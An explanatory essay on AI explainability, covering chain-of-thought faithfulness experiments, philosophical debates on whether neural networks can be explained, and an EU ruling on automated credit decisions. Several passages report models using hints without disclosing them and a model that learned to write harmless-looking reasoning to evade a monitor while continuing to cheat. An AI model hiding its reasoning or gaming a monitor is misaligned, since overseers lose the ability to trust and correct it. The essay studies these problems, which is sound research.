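The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or edited the text.

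| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer regardless of changes to its written reasoning, but on the algebra problems the answer often depended on that reasoning. On the logic problems, the reasoning affected the answers without making them more accurate.

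Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text helped for reasons other than its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come only from more time to calculate. Paraphrasing it made little difference, which suggests that the model had not hidden information in its choice of words. The result with dots may not apply to every model, because Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to use meaningless filler, particularly after training designed for it.

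Smaller models often depended on their written reasoning more than larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this finding came from a single family of models. The finding may also reflect the questions more than the models, since a larger model can answer more of them without written reasoning.

Later tests are more precise. *LIFT* (2025) defines a graded version of the truncation test, which compares the probability of the answer with and without the reasoning from step i onwards:

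score = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before i).

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about 1.1. If it stays at 0.9, the score is 0, and the earlier steps had already determined the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps and examines the model's internal states. It looks for a "reasoning horizon", the point in the text where steps have the most causal influence.

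A changed answer is still weak evidence that the model followed the edited steps. In the Huhulian example, the model chose 4.67% even though 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%, so the edit may just have disrupted its output. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) addresses this problem by using interventions that should lead to a known new answer and counting only changes to that answer. Interchange interventions rely on the same idea.

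An unchanged answer can also mislead researchers. Barez and colleagues describe deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answered 12, and they conclude that it had not relied on the step. But they also attribute such results to backup routes, as in the Hydra effect, so the model may have been using the step before it was deleted. As with Lender A's second rule, researchers would have to hold the backup fixed to find out whether it was.

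### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to Barez and colleagues that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network's calculation runs along many routes at once, so any short account of it in words must leave things out.

They gave three small models different kinds of hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a wrong option. By the hint test, at least 80% of the texts were unfaithful in every setting. Yet replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer for more than 20% of these texts in many settings, and for 60% in one.

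Their most useful experiment separates two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It may act directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. The method resembles activation patching, except that the researchers move a piece of text from one run to another:

- The direct effect is the rise in the probability of the suggested answer when they add the hint but keep the reasoning from the run without it.
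- The indirect effect is the rise when they leave the hint out but insert the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint.

Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither change, 0.3 with only the hint, and 0.5 with only the inserted reasoning. Subtracting the 0.1 baseline gives a direct effect of 0.2 and an indirect effect of 0.4. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the questions.

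This also affects how we should read the 2023 experiment. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats it as a test of whether the question affects the answer only through the text. On this reading, the texts stayed roughly constant while the answers changed, so the question must have affected the answers by another route. But the texts changed too, because the models wrote arguments for the answers they gave. The pattern in the options could have changed the arguments, which could then have changed the answers.

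Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint, counting only attempts where the model adopted it. For one model, the chance that at least one text mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model that never reported the hint would not start after more attempts.

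That is less convincing. If each text has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is about 81%, but an applicant who receives one explanation still has only a 10% chance of learning the truth. The researchers reply that chance mentions should increase similarly for every hint, whereas the figures for two of their three hints hardly rose in the small models. But a hint mentioned in one text in a thousand would reach less than 2% after 16 attempts, so different starting rates could explain the difference. These figures also depend on a language model to detect mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real.

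The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be a cause of the answer and still be unfaithful because it omits other causes. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. How much an omission matters depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose an applicant's surname leads a model to write a harsh assessment of her missed payment, and the assessment leads it to reject her application. The written reasoning caused the rejection, and editing it might reverse the decision. But the surname was also a cause, and probably the one she would most want to know about.

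Barez and colleagues have a stronger argument when they object to how people use chains of thought. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used them and estimated that 244 treated them as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine. They also compare chains of thought to human rationalisation, in which people sincerely give reasons that did not produce their decisions. This similarity may explain why chains of thought are so persuasive.

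### Tasks that are too long to do without writing

A stronger defence of written reasoning is that a model may need it to reach an answer. A model with 18 layers has only 18 successive stages of calculation before it produces the next word. If a task needs hundreds of calculations that each depend on the one before, the model may be unable to finish in one pass through the network. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) makes the general point that writing out steps increases what a model can compute.

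*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits Scott Emmons and colleagues with demonstrating that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning has to carry part of the computation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It recommends thinking of the text as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, instead of as a story about how the model thinks. The text might then contain enough information for developers to monitor a model even if it leaves out some causes of the model's answers.

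In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated part of the research by Emmons and colleagues with 11 models. Some hints simply stated an answer, while others required a calculation to find it. All the models followed simple hints without disclosing them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess was only 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, but 38 for GPT-5.5. When a hint required a calculation, the models chose the suggested answer about as often as they did with no hint, so there was little sign that they could use complex hints silently. This does not show that they disclose complex hints when they do use them, because they seem to have used them rarely.

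The argument from difficulty also applies only to what a model needs to write down. A model planning a long series of payments may need to record each balance, but not why it favours one creditor. The argument also doesn't show that the words mean what they appear to mean, although the paraphrasing test gives some evidence that they did in one older model.

Training can also weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answers. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and lowered the model's reward for suspicious passages. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. A programmer could also hide what a rule-based program does by rewriting the messages it prints, but an engineer could still check which rules fired.

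*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write their reasoning out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Changes in model design could have a larger effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend this approach until nobody could read the steps of a model's reasoning. Some experimental systems already do without written steps. In systems such as Coconut and CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) discusses, the network feeds its activations back into itself in place of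 words. The intermediate steps affect the answer but are lists of numbers, and researchers have to intervene on them to find out what they contribute.

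## Whether the two kinds of system differ in principle or in degree

People can read a lending rule in a symbolic system, while a neural network's activations are long lists of numbers. Some conclude that we can explain only symbolic systems. Others think networks are harder to explain only because they are larger. They disagree partly about how the systems work and partly about what counts as an explanation.

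### The white-box argument

Kalmykov and Kalmykov hold that the difference is one of principle, and call symbolic AI "a completely transparent white box". In outline, they argue:

1. Each symbol in a symbolic system stands for a specific concept.
2. Each step applies an explicit rule, so a person can follow it.
3. Someone who can follow every step can reproduce the whole decision from its components.
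4. Being able to reproduce a process in this way is understanding it.
5. People cannot logically trace the causes of a network's decisions.
6. So people can understand the decisions of symbolic systems but not those of networks.

Some researchers compare searching for logic inside a neural network to looking for thoughts in a brain with a scalpel and electrodes. They would rather build a symbolic system to check the network's decisions.

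In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the AI researcher Walid Saba gives a reason for the fifth step. He imagines two robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit procedures for adding and multiplying, so it can evaluate any such expression and explain how. The other learned from examples, and it answers by finding the most similar one in its memory. Saba thinks that neural networks are like the second robot, and that making them larger would not help. In his view, a network breaks its inputs into tiny features that mean nothing to us, so "the original components are lost" and nobody can explain the output in terms of them.

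But a network can mix its inputs without losing them. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum. Neither unit stands for a single input, yet the output is always 2x₁, so we can explain it entirely by x₁. Such explanations are much harder to find in a large network, but Saba's argument works only if they are impossible.

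Saba also conflates whether a system can explain its own calculation with whether people can explain it. A pocket calculator follows explicit procedures but cannot explain them, although its engineers can. Training can also produce a method rather than a memory of examples. The network that learned modular addition from 30% of the possible pairs used trigonometry to answer the rest. An explicit procedure for addition has the advantage of working for any numbers, whereas the network could not add numbers outside the range it was built for. But this advantage concerns how widely a method applies, not whether we can explain it.

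The Kalmykovs' first four steps mix claims about logic with claims about size. A person can, as a matter of logic, follow each step of a rule program, but the same is true of a network, where each step is a multiplication, an addition or a simple function. Whether a person can follow all the steps depends on the system's size, and the 200-terabyte proof is a symbolic case that no person can follow in full. The claim that reproducing a process is understanding it does not distinguish the two kinds of system if a computer may do the reproducing. Only the claim that each symbol stands for a concept could separate them in principle.

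Even that claim does not hold for symbolic systems in general, as the Kalmykovs partly recognise. They list four barriers that have held symbolic AI back for half a century:

- mathematical methods that do not show how the parts of a system interact;
- the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary words;
- the lack of an agreed general system of concepts;
- combinatorial explosion, where a program has to search through so many options that it might not finish before the end of the universe.

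They think a term has an exact meaning only within a general theory of its subject. Lenders have no such theory, so by this standard a rule about "reliable" applicants is not transparent either. They also accept that transformers are more explainable than older networks. If some symbolic systems are opaque and some networks are more explainable than others, the distinction between white and black boxes does not match the one between symbolic and neural systems.

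### Can something be too complex to explain?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing it explains any less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis, and defend it on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science:

- On the deductive-nomological account, an explanation is a sound deductive argument that needs at least one law among its premises. A steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract iron-containing metals and someone has brought a magnet near.
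- On the inductive-statistical account, the premises include a statistical law and make the event probable. A mutation in the gene *BRCA1* makes breast cancer more likely, which helps explain why a patient with the mutation has it.
- On the causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to an event. A causal process carries its structure continuously through space and time, as a sound wave does, and processes interact when they meet and change each other. Noise-cancelling headphones work because one wave meets another of the opposite phase.
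- On the mechanistic account, an explanation describes the parts of a system and how their activities produce the result.

All four kinds of explanation apply to the breast-tissue network. Its weights and a mammogram's pixel values together entail the mammogram's rating. Its training procedure and data make its ratings likely to match the experts'. The operations each layer performs are causal processes, the signals between layers are causal interactions, and the neurons and layers are the parts of a mechanism.

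These kinds of explanation still apply to more complex systems. Lender B refuses whenever 2N + D + M is at least 3, so it will refuse someone with debt, a missed payment and no guarantor. If the lender used 1,000 facts with 1,000 weights, the sum would take longer to work out, but the refusal would still follow from the rule. Likewise, a causal story can include more interactions, and a mechanism more parts, without becoming a different kind of explanation.

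The statistical account fits the thesis less neatly. Suppose the network matches the experts on 90% of mammograms, and this explains why it matched them on a particular one. We then learn that this image came from an old scanner, and that the network matches the experts on only 30% of such images, which makes the match improbable. Erasmus and colleagues would call the explanation less successful but still an explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that a statistical law cannot explain an event it makes improbable. However, the problem comes from the content of the new fact, not from the added length of the explanation.

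More seriously, a deductive explanation can cite the wrong cause. Lender A refuses everyone who has missed a payment and has no guarantor. The applicant with debt, a missed payment and no guarantor fits that description, so her refusal can be deduced. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the missed payment did not cause her refusal, because the debt rule fired first.

Erasmus and colleagues know that the older accounts have trouble with irrelevant premises and that Woodward's account, which relies on interventions, might help. They set it aside because they think it also requires explanations to be deep or satisfying. Setting it aside seems a mistake for decisions about people, where the cause is usually what matters. But the thesis still holds on Woodward's account, because whether changing one fact among thousands would reverse a decision does not depend on how long it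 takes to find out.

### Is a list of weights a law?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez calls the claim that opaque systems are explainable "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if an explanation is just whatever caused the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that people can always describe those causes truthfully.

One of Páez's reasons is that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different sets of weights predict equally well. This is a problem for an outsider who sees only the data and the predictions, but an engineer who has the file can print the weights. Páez also objects that in a nonlinear network the effect of one input depends on the others. The same is true of Lender A's rules, where debt counts only if the applicant has no guarantor.

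Páez's argument about laws is better. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive account, required laws to be general, so a finite list of particular facts is not a law. Páez thinks a description of a trained network is only such a list, stating that one weight is 0.8, another is −1.5, and so on. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the weights define a function that covers every possible input, including mammograms that nobody has taken. But the function still belongs to one network, and Hempel wanted laws that mention no particular thing.

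If this requirement disqualifies the network, it also disqualifies the three lending rules, which describe one lender's policy. So the deductive account may be a poor choice for AI systems, but the requirement gives no reason to think that rule programs are explainable and networks are not.

### Explaining a lot with a little

In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) respond to a different objection, from Yunus Prasetya. On the philosopher Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, tides and falling stones. The breast-tissue network, by contrast, uses an enormous number of weights to produce only ratings of breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that on this account complexity does make things less explainable.

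Erasmus and Brunet answer that a derivation that unifies less is still an explanation, just as an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. This is not entirely convincing, because Kitcher thought a derivation counts as an explanation by belonging to the set that best unifies our beliefs. Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a property of whole theories, and that AI research has some unifying theory. Gradient descent helps researchers analyse many systems, and the breast-tissue network's architecture can sort photographs into over 1,000 categories. But these shared principles mostly explain how networks learn, and the explanation of why the network rated this mammogram as dense still depends on its particular weights.

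Prasetya seems to be right about Kitcher's account, but his objection does not favour symbolic systems. MYCIN needed about 450 rules to diagnose one group of infections, which is also a lot of premises for a narrow range of conclusions. By this standard, a neuron with three weights does better than a program with thousands of rules.

### Moving the difficulty to understanding

Erasmus and colleagues do not deny that complexity causes trouble. They think it makes explanations harder to understand, and that critics have mistaken this for a lack of explanations. Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as turning an explanation into a more understandable one. They describe several ways to do this:

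- Narrow the explanation to fewer cases. If a network outputs |x|, the size of a number without its sign, we can explain its outputs for positive numbers by saying that it returns the input unchanged.
- Replace an unfamiliar term with a familiar one, such as a variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue".
- Approximate the network with a simpler function.
- Keep the premises and the conclusion, but find a shorter deduction that connects them.

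All of these could help with a rule program as well, especially one whose terms are codes like "X17".

So the thesis succeeds largely by moving the difficulty from explanation to understanding. This is useful because it stops a company from claiming that no explanation of its network's decisions exists. But it makes "explainable" much less informative, since the word now applies to every network and to the 200-terabyte proof. It also does not refute the conclusion of the white-box argument, which is about understanding. Erasmus and colleagues could agree with the Kalmykovs that nobody understands how a large network rates a mammogram. To settle whether networks differ from rule systems in principle, we need to know what prevents people from understanding the networks.

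### What makes a network opaque?

Søgaard (2024) takes up this question in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. He cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter for drawing conclusions from it. This definition depends on the person as well as the process, so a network might be opaque to us but not to a being with a much better memory. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them.

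Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A neural network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. He looks for the source of each by taking a small model that people find transparent, such as a short decision tree, adding one typical property of neural networks, and asking whether the model becomes opaque.

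| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity: values that vary smoothly | no | no |
| Nonlinearity: effects that are not simply proportional | no | no |
| Instrumentality: internal values with no assigned meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality: learning from small batches in sequence | no | yes, if the order affects the result |

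A short decision tree can test continuous variables such as height and age and still be easy to follow. Many tax systems are nonlinear because a different rate applies above a threshold, and taxpayers can still work with them. But nobody can understand a tree with a million nested conditions as a whole. Even a network with two weights may be hard to trace back to its training data if each weight depends on the order of thousands of examples and nobody recorded that order.

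The most controversial entry is instrumentality, since the white-box argument relies on the idea that a network's internal values mean nothing. Søgaard compares a hidden unit to the concept of mass, which we can treat as shorthand for volume times density. We can understand a unit by its formula, even if it has no name, unless it combines so many inputs that the formula is too large to follow. On this view, a small network can be transparent and a huge rule system can be opaque. Søgaard even suggests that no small model is inference-opaque.

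Whether symbolic and neural systems differ in principle or in degree depends on how we measure size. Søgaard mostly counts parameters, but the Game of Life has a very short rule and can still take 1,103 steps to settle from five live cells, so the number of steps must count too. The tiny XOR networks are also a difficult case, because a person can check all four inputs by hand and still be unable to tell which of thousands of interpretations describes the network's method.

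Testing one property at a time may also miss how the properties combine. A computer can quickly find the smallest set of facts that guarantees a single neuron's decision, but doing so can be far harder for a multilayer network of the same size. Søgaard replies to a similar objection that some small models have several of these properties at once and are still transparent. This is a fair reply about small models, but it does not show that large models of the same size are equally opaque.

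In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), K. A. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. Someone may know the lender's three rules but miss a typing error that makes the program read the wrong column. With a neural network, often nobody can say what algorithm the weights carry out, even though the code is short and readable and an engineer can log every number in a run. A trace is a record of a run, so it does not guarantee transparency of the algorithm in either kind of system. MYCIN's traces, for example, did not show which parts of its question order were a deliberate strategy.

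### Simple models are simple in different ways

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, gives reasons to doubt that there is a single scale, from transparent to opaque, on which all systems differ by degree. He compares linear models with small decision trees, both considered highly interpretable, and finds that people understand them in different ways.

In a linear model, a change in one input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. With repayments of 8,000, for example, another 8,000 of income adds 0.8 to the lending neuron's total whether the applicant is rich or poor. A tree divides the possible cases into regions and gives each region its own answer, so the answer in one region can't be used to predict the answer in another. The three lending rules are like a tree in this respect. Raising an applicant's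 income from 20,000 to 23,000 changes nothing, but raising it to 24,000 can turn a refusal into an approval.

Räz identifies four things that affect how well people can understand what a model does: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear the effect of each input is, and how much the inputs interact. A model can be simple in one respect and complex in another. A model that adds up a separate curve for each input has no interactions, but the curves can be complicated. A short decision tree may involve a lot of interaction and still be easy to read. But a tree without a size limit can fit any finite set of data, however irregular, so decision trees are not necessarily interpretable.

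Deep networks do badly on all four of Räz's factors, which helps explain why they seem to be a different kind of system. But a rule system with thousands of interacting conditions also does badly on most of them. Räz considers only the relation between inputs and outputs, so his factors do not distinguish Lender A from Lender B. They also leave out whether anyone had a reason for including each part, which is where a hand-written rule differs most clearly from a trained weight.

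### Is interpretability the right thing to ask for?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability has no clear meaning and may not be an important problem in its own right. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise her view, searching for a definition encourages people to treat every problem with opaque systems as a lack of transparency, when those problems may have other solutions.

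We can often test a system without looking inside it. If we suspect a lender of discriminating against women, we can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. If we doubt that the lender's predictions are accurate, we can check who repaid. Both tests work equally well for rule-based systems and neural networks.

Räz replies that a concept can be varied without being unclear. Mathematicians prove theorems by many different methods, but they can still check whether a proof is acceptable. Similarly, we can say exactly what we understand about a linear model or a small decision tree, even though the two cases have little in common.

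Both points seem right, but they leave out the applicant, who may want to know what caused her refusal even if tests of the system's overall behaviour reassure a regulator. Tests of inputs and outputs would not show her whether Lender A or Lender B had refused her, although the causes would be different.

The alternative to a network is often a person, whose decisions may be even harder to explain. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who now diagnoses sleep apnoea in another man with bushy eyebrows. She may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her. Engineers can print out a network's reasoning or retrain it without those patients, but nobody can do either with the doctor. This is a good reason not to demand more of networks than of doctors, though a doctor can answer questions and reconsider.

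### What a lender has to tell an applicant

A case before the Court of Justice of the European Union tested these ideas in practice. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and in February 2025 the court ruled on what that information must include (case C-203/22).

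The court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

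The law therefore requires more than an explanation in the sense Erasmus and colleagues defend. A network's weights and inputs would entail the decision, but a list of them would not satisfy the court. A full trace of a large rule program would not satisfy it either, even if every line were readable. *Seeing without knowing* raises a similar doubt about transparency in general, questioning whether opening a black box would ever be enough.

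Lender A and Lender B could both truthfully write the same short statement, that the applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor, or with neither the debt nor the missed payment. But the duty to describe the procedure actually applied may require more. Lender A would then have to explain that it refused her under its debt rule and never got to the rule about missed payments, and Lender B that it added the three facts together.

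Both letters are easy to write because both systems are small. With a large multilayer network or an unrestricted set of logical rules, it may be impractical even to find the smallest change that would have reversed a decision.
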